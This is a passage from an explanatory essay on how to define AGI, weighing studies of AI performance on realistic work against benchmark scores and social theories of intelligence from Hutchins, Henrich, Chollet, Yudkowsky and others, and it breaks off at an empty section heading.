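Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* illustrated the argument with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and her next task will be just as specific to it. Building a training programme for each task would take more effort than it saved,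 whereas a human assistant learns from a few corrections. He expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

His forecast has since changed far more than his opinion of current systems. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, his *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". He still thought that models' weak ability to learn made them less productive. But he now expects them to automate AI research first, because its results are easy to check, and expects automated research to produce the missing abilities. A year earlier, he had called it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability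 to learn would discover how to build AGI.

So Patel's new forecast isn't a retraction of his argument about shared context. But most of his evidence for that argument is his own experience with a podcast, and larger studies are needed to tell whether models that do well on tests generally do badly at work.

### Finished work for experts and clients

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, is the closest of these studies to an ordinary exam. Its 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, come from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals drew them from their own work, and a typical task took an expert about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

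In the first results, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for its own GPT-5.4. The score counts ties in the model's favour, so 50% doesn't mean that the model and the experts did equally well. If graders called 20% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, the model would score 60%.

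GDPval tests models on realistic tasks under exam-like conditions. Each task comes with the instructions and files it requires, and the main test allows a single attempt with no chance to ask the client clarifying questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can produce professional documents when somebody else has already decided what is wanted. It provides almost no evidence about whether the model could have worked out what was wanted from three months of meetings.

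The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI systems on 240 whole freelance projects in fields including architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The freelancers who originally did the projects took 29 hours on average, with a median of about 12. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system in the first results, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

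The index doesn't prove that AI fails at real work because it lacks context, though it is sometimes cited as proof of this. The freelancers also started with only a brief and some files, and most had presumably never worked for the client. The AI systems failed for more ordinary reasons, such as leaving out parts of the job, producing files that would not open, or doing amateurish work. This fits Greenblatt's explanation better than Patel's. The projects also involved much more sound, video and 3D design than GDPval's tasks, so the difference between 47.6% and 2.5% doesn't measure the effect of making work more realistic.

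METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared automated tests with professional judgement of the same work. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, in which a model passes if its repair satisfies a set of automated tests. METR researchers showed such repairs to four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code. They reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that had passed.

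That figure already allows for how strict the maintainers were. When they reviewed human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted, they would have accepted only 68% of them. Some of the AI's repairs did not work properly or broke other code, while others worked but did not meet the project's quality standards. Knowing those standards is a clear case of shared context, since maintainers don't write all of them down. However, the models had only one attempt. A new human contributor whose first version is rejected gets comments and sends in another, and METR's researchers did not claim that the models would have failed if they could do the same.

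### Developers on their own projects

Shared context matters more when the person has years of it. METR's best-known experiment, from the first half of 2025, studied 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for several years. Each developer listed fixes and new features that the project needed regardless of the experiment. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

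The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, reports that they had expected it to speed them up by 24% and still thought afterwards that it had sped them up by 20%. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, says the study doesn't explain the mistake and that time is only one aspect of productivity.

Lack of context is a plausible reason for the slowdown. Developers who know a project very well have the least to gain from an assistant that lacks that knowledge, and may spend longer explaining a task than they would doing it. But the experiment only compared work done with AI to work done without it. Measuring how much of the delay was due to missing context would require comparing models that had the context with models that lacked it.

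METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. According to Dubach, it included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

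Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, also warn that the new data are unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

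A study can miss a large benefit from AI if developers leave out tasks they don't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her 25% of her time overall, but if she leaves the first five out of the study, the researchers will find that it saves her nothing. Becker and colleagues therefore think their estimates of the time saved are probably too low. A developer's refusal to work without AI isn't proof that it helps, though, because developers in the first experiment mistakenly thought it was helping them.

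Developers also work in teams, where reviewing each other's code takes some of the time. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the economists Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million records of work at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendars. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, the economists could compare what changed at firms that had just adopted it with what changed at firms that had not. AI made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review each code change, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share for revision.

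A small calculation shows how much this can matter. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times as fast. If writing code is half the job and becomes 12 times as fast, the whole job is only about 1.8 times as fast. If reviewing also becomes slower, the gain is smaller still. A test of writing code could show an enormous improvement while the firm noticed a modest one, and both would be right.

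Longer reviews might mean that the AI's code was worse or that there was more of it to review. Revisions also became more common, which suggests that quality was part of the problem. Either way, people were using their knowledge of the project to finish work that AI had started. That work would be part of the result in an assessment of the team, but an assessment of the model should count it against the model.

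### Whether the fault lies in the model

A new accountant also knows nothing about her firm's clients on the first day. Her employer gives her access to the files, introduces her to colleagues and answers her questions for months. The employer may be to blame if a model does poor work with only one paragraph of instructions and a spreadsheet. Miessler makes this reply more bluntly in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*. He argues that Patel has run into limits that exist only for people who aren't using the tools fully, and that Patel's hundred hours of tinkering weren't enough.

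Better access would help in some cases, but it can supply only the context that somebody has recorded. Employees also learn by trying things and seeing how a client reacts. If users must also spend hundreds of hours learning what to tell a model, they are doing some of the work that a good employee does without help. Patel adds that access should be easy for a system as capable as a person, since it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes.

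An employer could separate the effects of access and learning by giving a model and a new employee the same files and the same helpful colleague, then comparing their work more than once. Suppose the model scores 70 out of 100 on the first day and stays there, while the employee starts at 50 and gains 5 points a month. The model leads by 20 points on the first day, but the employee catches up after four months and is 10 points ahead after six. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the study of maintainers measure only first-day performance, so they can neither confirm nor refute Patel's claim about the sixth month.

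Optimists about AI memory think models may not need to learn the way humans do. Patel presents their case fairly in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If new employees take six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep a record of six months' work in its context window and consult all of it at once. At the 50,000 characters a day assumed earlier, that record would be about 36 times as long as ARC Prize's standard harness allows.

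Even if the whole record fitted, the model would still have Otto's problem of noticing, unprompted, when an entry matters. According to TheZvi's (2026) summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei told Patel that learning within the context window falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. By late November, Patel still couldn't employ a model as a video editor, though this was only one person's test on a single job.

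Another reply is that field studies describe models nobody uses any more, which is clearly true of METR's first experiment, in 2025. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all had eight hours of active time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. Opus 4.6 had come out only in February 2026 and was itself much newer than the models in the 2025 experiment.

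METR published this as an unpolished note on a pilot, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But AI help is unlikely to have improved this much on one programming task and not at all on developers' own projects. The 19% slowdown should therefore no longer count as evidence about today's systems.

METR got a quick answer from the pilot by using a fixed task. This avoided most of the problems that spoiled its second experiment, because participants couldn't hold back the tasks they preferred to do with AI. The task also had an obvious measure of success, the script's running time. But it didn't draw on developers' years of knowledge about their own projects, which had made the earlier experiments informative about shared context.

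Ongoing work is harder to measure than performance on a test. A developer can't repair the same fault twice, once with AI and once without, because the second time she knows the answer. Clients disagree about what good work is, and some mistakes appear only after a year. These problems make both successes and failures harder to interpret. Patel argues that companies train models best on tasks that they can repeat thousands of times in identical copies, and he thinks this is one reason models have been slow to learn to use ordinary websites. If he is right, AI will improve most slowly at the work that is hardest to measure.

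### How large the gap is now

The gap between test scores and performance seems fairly small for self-contained work that an expert can judge when it is finished. The main evidence is OpenAI's 83% on GDPval, but OpenAI both runs the test and sells the model. The gap was very large for whole freelance projects in October 2025, but the systems tested then are now a year out of date.

In software, the best guess is that experienced developers have gone from losing time with AI to saving some. Returning developers in METR's second experiment went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, and the real benefit is probably larger because of which people and tasks were missing from the experiment. The intervals for the two results overlap slightly, so the improvement isn't certain. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study got more code written but lost part of the gain in review.

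The evidence for larger gains is weaker. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, where staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, since employees gave them quickly in informal polls and an individual's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

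That estimate concerns well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers work that is easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

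Models have clearly become better at work since 2025, but the gap between their test scores and their performance at work hasn't necessarily shrunk. If a model's test score rises from 60 to 90 while the share of its work that an employer accepts rises from 20 to 40, both have improved and the gap has grown by 10 points. METR's researchers found tentative signs of this in the study of maintainers, where the share of acceptable repairs rose more slowly from model to model than the share that passed the tests. The gap can't keep growing forever, because a test score can't go above 100%. Once a benchmark is nearly saturated, any further progress at work will narrow the gap, even if the model has stopped improving at whatever the benchmark was meant to measure.

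Testers are also running out of ways to measure AI capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The experiments he discusses include simulated vending machines and a real café whose AI manager has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

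In jobs that depend on months of shared context, the gap is probably still large and may be shrinking slowly. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, because none of these studies followed a current model and a new employee through the same job for six months.

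## Intelligence as a product of culture and institutions

A new employee who overtakes an AI model after a few months in a job has a lot of help. Colleagues correct her, files record what her predecessors decided, and earlier generations worked out the methods of her profession. The strongest version of the situated view treats this help as part of the intelligence, which means that much of what people call human intelligence belongs to groups.

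### How a crew finds a ship's position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins provided the best-known case study in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), after watching navigation teams on US Navy ships. Close to land, a large ship has to know its position every few minutes. On the helicopter carrier he calls the *Palau*, the team repeated these steps about every three minutes:

1. The plotter, who works at the chart, chooses three landmarks.
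2. The recorder passes the choice by telephone to two bearing takers, who stand outside on opposite sides of the ship, and tells them when to take their readings.
3. The bearing takers point telescopic sights at the landmarks, read each one's compass direction off a scale, and report the numbers.
4. The recorder writes the numbers in a log, where the plotter can see them.
5. The plotter draws a line on the chart through each landmark at the reported angle. The ship must be somewhere on every line, so it is where the lines cross.
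6. The plotter estimates where the ship will be three minutes later and chooses landmarks for the next round.

Two lines are enough to give a position, and the third is a check. If somebody misreads a number, the lines usually form a large triangle instead of almost meeting at a point.

The bearing takers see the landmarks but don't know where the ship is. The plotter works that out, possibly without having seen any of the landmarks. The crew has therefore computed a position that no member computed alone, although an experienced navigator could have. On the open sea, where there is plenty of time between readings, one person often does the whole job.

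A breakdown gave Hutchins stronger evidence. When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the bearing takers could measure directions only relative to the ship's bow, and the team had to convert each one by hand:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation.

Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic and true north. Added to the compass heading, they give the ship's true heading, which is the same for all three landmarks. Converting every bearing from scratch takes nine additions, but a team that works out the true heading first needs only five. The crew struggled through a few dozen bearings before they settled into a division of labour that used this shortcut. Nobody had planned it, and Hutchins argues that the team found the arrangement before any of its members could have described it.

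So a group can do a task faster than any of its members could alone, and can improve in a way that none of them intended. The case doesn't settle whether the crew also has a mind. Turing based his model of computation on a person following rules with pencil and paper, and Hutchins thinks later AI researchers mistook this combination of person, tools and conventions for a model of what happens inside one person's head.

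### Skills too complicated to invent

The crew of the *Palau* also depended on people who had never been aboard, such as the surveyors who measured the coast for the chart. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls this kind of inheritance cumulative culture. Each generation keeps what earlier ones learned and adds to it, until people have skills that no individual could have invented.

*The Secret of Our Success* (2015) uses the example of cassava, a root that can release cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a clever cook who experimented might conclude that the other steps were unnecessary. The remaining cyanide would then slowly poison her family, with symptoms that might take years to appear. Her family would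 be safer if she copied all of her elders' steps without understanding them.

Henrich also uses a thought experiment about two populations. A "genius" has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up with a certain invention in a lifetime but has only one friend to learn from. A "butterfly" has a 1 in 1,000 chance but has ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention learns it half the time. If p is the chance of inventing it alone and k the number of friends, the share q who end up with the invention satisfies

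q = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q/2)ᵏ.

This gives 18% for the geniuses and 99.9% for the butterflies. The benefit of being sociable depends on how well people learn from each other. If butterflies learned from each friend only one time in twenty, about 0.2% of them would have the invention.

People do seem to be unusually good at learning from others. Henrich cites a 2007 experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of problems to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as copying a solution, the children got about three quarters right and the apes about a third. (The apes had to learn from human experimenters, which may have put them at a disadvantage.)

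### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion

In 2017 Chollet used similar ideas to argue against an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability that some people expect once AI systems can design better AI systems. His essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* makes roughly this argument:

1. Intelligence is situational. A brain works only with a particular body, environment and upbringing, so no intelligence is truly general.
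2. Brainpower is not what mainly limits people, since those with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world.
3. Most human intelligence is outside our brains, in books, computers, science and the rest of civilization.
4. It will therefore take a civilization to build an AI more intelligent than a person, and that AI will be no more able than a person to build its successor alone.
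5. Civilization already improves itself, but bottlenecks keep its progress roughly linear.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet supports the first premise with the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world has patterns, so it doesn't present all possible problems equally often. He gives the example of an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at

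(M + 1) / (M + N + 2),

which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. A program that always answers 73% does very well with one particular coin and badly with most others, whereas the rule can learn any fixed bias. A person can also notice that heads and tails are alternating, which the rule can't. None of the three is general in an absolute sense, but each handles more kinds of sequence than the one before. Chollet accepted something close to this in 2019, when he compared intelligence to physical fitness.

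Chollet also cites children who grow up without human company, who he says never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky points out that the visual cortex also develops badly without light, but nobody concludes that light contains the ability to see. Children have almost always grown up among people, so evolution could produce brains that rely on company to develop. Children's need for company therefore doesn't show how much of their later ability comes from it.

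Yudkowsky answers the second premise by arguing that people are all very alike. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, so we can learn little from his life about what such a brain could do. Yudkowsky prefers to compare humans with chimpanzees, which also live in an environment and a group but have never built a rocket. Henrich's evidence weakens this comparison, because much of the gap between a rocket engineer and a chimpanzee comes from what earlier people handed down. But chimpanzees lack the kind of brain that can use such an inheritance. A machine that learned from people's work much faster than we do might gain a similar advantage.

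Yudkowsky says Chollet can get from the third premise to the fourth only with a rule that no single system can go much further than a whole civilization has gone. Go is a counterexample. Human players had built up its strategy over centuries, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games.

Go is an unusually favourable case for Yudkowsky, because its rules determine who has won. A program that argued legal cases against itself for three days would need a way to judge which side deserved to win, and lawyers keep revising their view of that. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a machine can outdo a human tradition that has a fixed standard of success, but not that it can outdo a social practice whose members maintain and change the standard.

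Yudkowsky's other example is a chess match in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of players who coordinated online under four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains often don't combine efficiently. A supporter of the situated view could agree, since those players all worked on the same decision, while each member of the *Palau*'s crew had a different job. The supporter could also point out that Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players.

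Yudkowsky disputes the fifth premise by pointing out that the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly agrees that science has advanced at a steady pace in recent decades, but he blames human bureaucracy for this. He guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, their field might advance 50 times faster. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is inconsistent with Chollet's steady pace but falls short of an explosion.

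Yudkowsky shows that Chollet's conclusion does not follow from his premises. His critique leaves the third premise, that much of human intelligence lies outside individual brains, mostly intact, but he asks why this should slow down an AI with its own fast connection to its tools. He also says it makes little difference whether an AI is a hundred agents or a single one, as long as it pursues goals coherently. That may be right for someone worried about what AI will do, but a definition of AGI has to specify whether it applies to a single agent or a group.

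People who believe that groups hold much of human intelligence define AGI in three different ways. It could be a machine that becomes a competent member of human groups, in which case it will arrive later than test scores suggest. It could be a network of machines and people, which might arrive sooner and perhaps already exists. Or it could be a condition of society, in which case no machine will ever be AGI. These definitions are incompatible because a society could meet any one of them without meeting the other two.

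### A machine as a member of a community

The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) that no computer will be fluent in a human language, or pass a demanding Turing test, unless it is fully embedded in human society. Communities decide what counts as using a word correctly and keep changing those standards, so a speaker who stops taking part will gradually fall behind current usage.

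Collins had tested part of this idea on himself. He spent decades talking to gravitational-wave physicists without doing their research himself. In 2006, nine of these physicists compared his written answers to technical questions with those of a real colleague. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. He concluded that someone can learn a community's language by talking to its members, without taking part in their practical work.

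Language models are strong evidence against Collins's claim that computers would have to be embedded in a community to become fluent in its language. GPT-4.5 passed the 2025 Turing test mentioned earlier, although nobody had brought it up in a community. Those conversations lasted five minutes and the judges weren't specialists, so a defender of Collins can fairly ask for a harder test. But the models' fluency in ordinary conversation is no longer in serious doubt.

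A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. The models learned from text written by members of communities, so they may have acquired the language at second hand. If so, they should do worst where a community's standards are recent, disputed or unwritten. The software maintainers in METR's study were partly applying standards of this kind. Collins's method would provide a better test. Specialists could question a model and a colleague about what their field has come to regard as good work over the past few months, with both allowed to read everything published. If the model did as well as the colleague, that would count against the weaker claim too.

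Membership also involves more than talking like a member. An accountant answers for her mistakes, and other accountants may accept her arguments for changing a rule. If a definition of AGI required this of a machine, AGI would arrive later than under a test-based definition, partly because the machine might first have to learn on the job and partly because people would have to accept it. The need for acceptance is a problem for the definition, because if accountants refused to admit any machine, AGI would never arrive in accountancy, however capable the machines were.

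### A network that is general when its members are not

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and they say that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". They expect people and billions of AI agents to combine in a similar way, and think the picture of a future AI as a single enormous mind is almost certainly wrong. They conclude that in a real sense the next intelligence explosion "is already here".

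Part of their evidence comes from inside individual models. Earlier research by members of the same group found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 solve hard problems by writing out something like a debate, with different viewpoints that question and check each other. When the researchers prompted or amplified this conversational style, the models became more accurate. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the style more common.

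The experiment is good evidence that debate is a useful way to reason. But a single model wrote all the parts, much as a person might list the arguments for and against taking a job, and most people would say that person did the thinking alone. The models were also trained on huge amounts of human argument, which may partly explain the style.

Evans and colleagues also see an early sign of machine societies in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, but the example is doubtful. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of writing by AI agents, calls Moltbook's material uniquely messy and notes that some participants in such exchanges could be humans pretending to be agents.

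Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, explain in more detail how a network could become general, a result they call "patchwork AGI". No single agent in the network has general ability, but the agents have different skills and tools, and they pass tasks to whichever of them can do the work. For example, a group of agents could produce a financial report even if none of them could do so alone. A coordinating agent might ask a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends. The coordinator would then write the summary.

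The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, think cost will push companies in this direction, since a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks. General ability might build up gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. They describe this form of AGI as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, and warn that it could arrive without anyone noticing.

Combining skills doesn't guarantee reliable work. If each of the four agents does its part correctly 90% of the time and nobody checks the results, the report will be right only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time. A network also can't get from its members an ability that none of them has. Several agents can split up a document that is too long for any one of them to read, but if none of them can learn from its mistakes, sharing tasks won't by itself enable the group to do so.

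Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across enough areas of thought to count as general. They don't say how many areas are enough, so someone still has to choose the tasks and the threshold, just as when testing a single model. They describe such a network as a possible future, while Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas claim that the intelligence explosion has already begun.

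If human institutions count as part of the network, general ability is much older than AI. A large country in 1950 could do every intellectual task that any of its citizens could do, and many that none could do alone. A network should therefore count as *artificial* general intelligence only if people do a limited share of the work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network could still qualify "in a weaker sense" if people did only narrow or physical tasks while the AI agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. This sensible limit excludes most of today's offices, where people still set the objectives.

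### AGI as a condition of society

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, start from much the same history as Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas but reach a very different conclusion. They compare large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know. A price summarizes a vast amount of information about who wants a product and what it costs to make, so people can act on it without knowing the details. Similarly, a language model produces a compressed and imperfect summary of what people have written. Someone who asks it for help with a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers. On this view, it is a mistake to ask when such a system will become a general intelligence, just as it would be to ask this about a library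 catalogue.

Farrell has since developed the idea with the statistician Cosma Shalizi in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They use the term "coarse-graining" for a picture that leaves out most details but is still good enough to act on. Macaques keep track of who would win a fight by exchanging signals of submission, so they don't have to remember every encounter. Human societies are too large for that and depend on prices, censuses and official categories. Language models add another kind of coarse-graining, and Farrell and Shalizi ask how it will interact with the older ones. They also caution that statistical models gain accuracy in common situations by losing it in rare ones.

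In their 2025 article, Farrell and colleagues limit their argument by conceding that some intelligence belongs to individuals. They say that markets and print work only because individual people can perceive a changing world, revise their ideas about it and set new goals. Without people who invent things, there would be nothing worth copying. Their case against AGI therefore depends on whether machines have these abilities. In March 2025 they thought that AI systems were very far from having them and that larger models would not change this. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 now make "very far" hard to defend for perceiving a changing world and revising ideas about it. The games are small and have built-in goals, so they provide little evidence about whether AI systems can set new goals.

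One of the four, James Evans, is also the first author of the 2026 paper about societies of AI agents. Both papers treat intelligence as social, but they disagree about what AI is. The first paper calls it a mistake to think of large models as agents, while the 2026 paper predicts that people will share institutions with billions of agents built from them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach the third answer through economics. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. Capability is a property of the AI system itself, but how much power the system has depends on what people allow it to do. For example, a model may be able to design an experiment, but the laboratory decides whether the model can order the materials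 and run the experiment.

They apply this distinction to the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. In their view, outperforming people at most work describes the state of the world and can't be a property of an AI system, so testing for it in a laboratory is a "category error". No system can do the job of a medical researcher, for instance, if society won't let AI perform large experiments on people.

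Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of change to take decades, as it did with electricity. Jotwell, where legal scholars review new work, summarises their three stages as invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool. Because a model's effects depend on the later stages, Narayanan and Kapoor think people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion left no doubt that it worked.

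The example of the medical researcher proves less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A surgeon whose hospital bars her from operating still has her skill, and one can reasonably ask what an AI could do if people let it. They reply that nobody can know this until organisations have tried AI widely, because no simulation is realistic enough. That is a good reason to be uncertain about a system's capability, but not to deny that it has any until people adopt it.

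*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another difficulty. It describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee that chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI advisers. Such an adviser would have very little power of its own, but it is hard to see how it could fall far short of human-level intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction can explain why the adviser's arrival might not transform the economy at once, but it doesn't make the adviser any less capable.

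AGI has also been a condition of society in a more literal sense, because a contract could give a machine that status. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) observes that the AGI threshold in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft changed both companies' incentives even when the technology stayed the same, and may have rewarded delay and vagueness. According to the newsletter post *Why there is no AGI*, the companies removed the clause in April 2026 and replaced it with a fixed date in 2032. They evidently found that they did not need to decide whether a machine was AGI.

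### A better machine or a better-organised society

Fletcher and Khan propose asking which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives can produce general intelligence, instead of which model is smartest. The main objection to such definitions is that they can't distinguish a better machine from a better-organised society. If a hospital begins diagnosing more patients correctly, it may have bought a better model, or it may have started sending test results to the right doctor. A definition based only on the hospital's results would count both as progress towards AGI.

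One reply is to use two words, as Jebari and Lundborg (2018) do in *The intelligence explosion revisited*. They reserve "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and use "techne" for the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. In these terms, the Sumerian scribe had ordinary human intelligence, and his accounting system added to his society's techne. This removes the confusion but gives up the claim that intelligence itself belongs to groups.

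The best reply keeps that claim and relies on comparison. To find out what a model contributes, researchers can put different models into the same institution, and to find out what the institution contributes, they can put the same model into different ones. Suppose they score two models in two hospitals:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Badly organised hospital | 40 | 50 |
| Well-organised hospital | 60 | 90 |

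The newer model is better in both hospitals, so its advantage can't be due to better organisation. But it adds 30 points in the well-organised hospital and only 10 in the other, because good organisation lets it do more. If a hospital improves from 40 to 90 by changing both its model and its organisation, there is no single correct way to divide the 50 points between them. One convention is to average over the two orders in which the changes could be made, which gives 20 points to the model and 30 to the organisation.

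The comparison therefore answers the objection better for rankings than for thresholds. With a threshold of 80, the newer model would qualify in one hospital and fail in the other, so a situated definition would have to specify the institution as well as the score. It would also have to keep that institution fixed as models improved, even though real hospitals will reorganise around each new model.

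## What one AI system counts as under each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Few claims of AGI have come from people so close to the technology, so Astra is a good test case for the rival definitions.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

The journalist Arthur Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that Brockman softened his claim when reporters pressed him. Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, and said he personally thought it did. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a more careful remark from the same launch, that in a couple of years people may look back and date the arrival of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. OpenAI's launch page does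 not call Astra AGI.

Brockman came closest to a definition before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but the idea had turned out to be "blurry". He cares whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He thinks it is a detail whether it does this by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself. He predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", but didn't say where that threshold was.

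He had been more specific earlier in 2026, when, according to R&D World, he considered himself "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, in the form of AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor. It is hard to call that almost any task, though the benchmark may be harder than most people's computer work.

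Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter, posting on X that "AGI has arrived." Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* notes that he added that 400,000 GPUs, the kind of chip Nvidia sells, were coming online next. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) points out that he offered no definition or further evidence.

Earlier in the year, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. Under his threshold, which R&D World calls modest, an AI agent would qualify if it made an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app was popular only briefly. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Outsiders could check whether a billion-dollar app existed, but its value would depend on the market as well as on the agent's ability.

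### What other people answered

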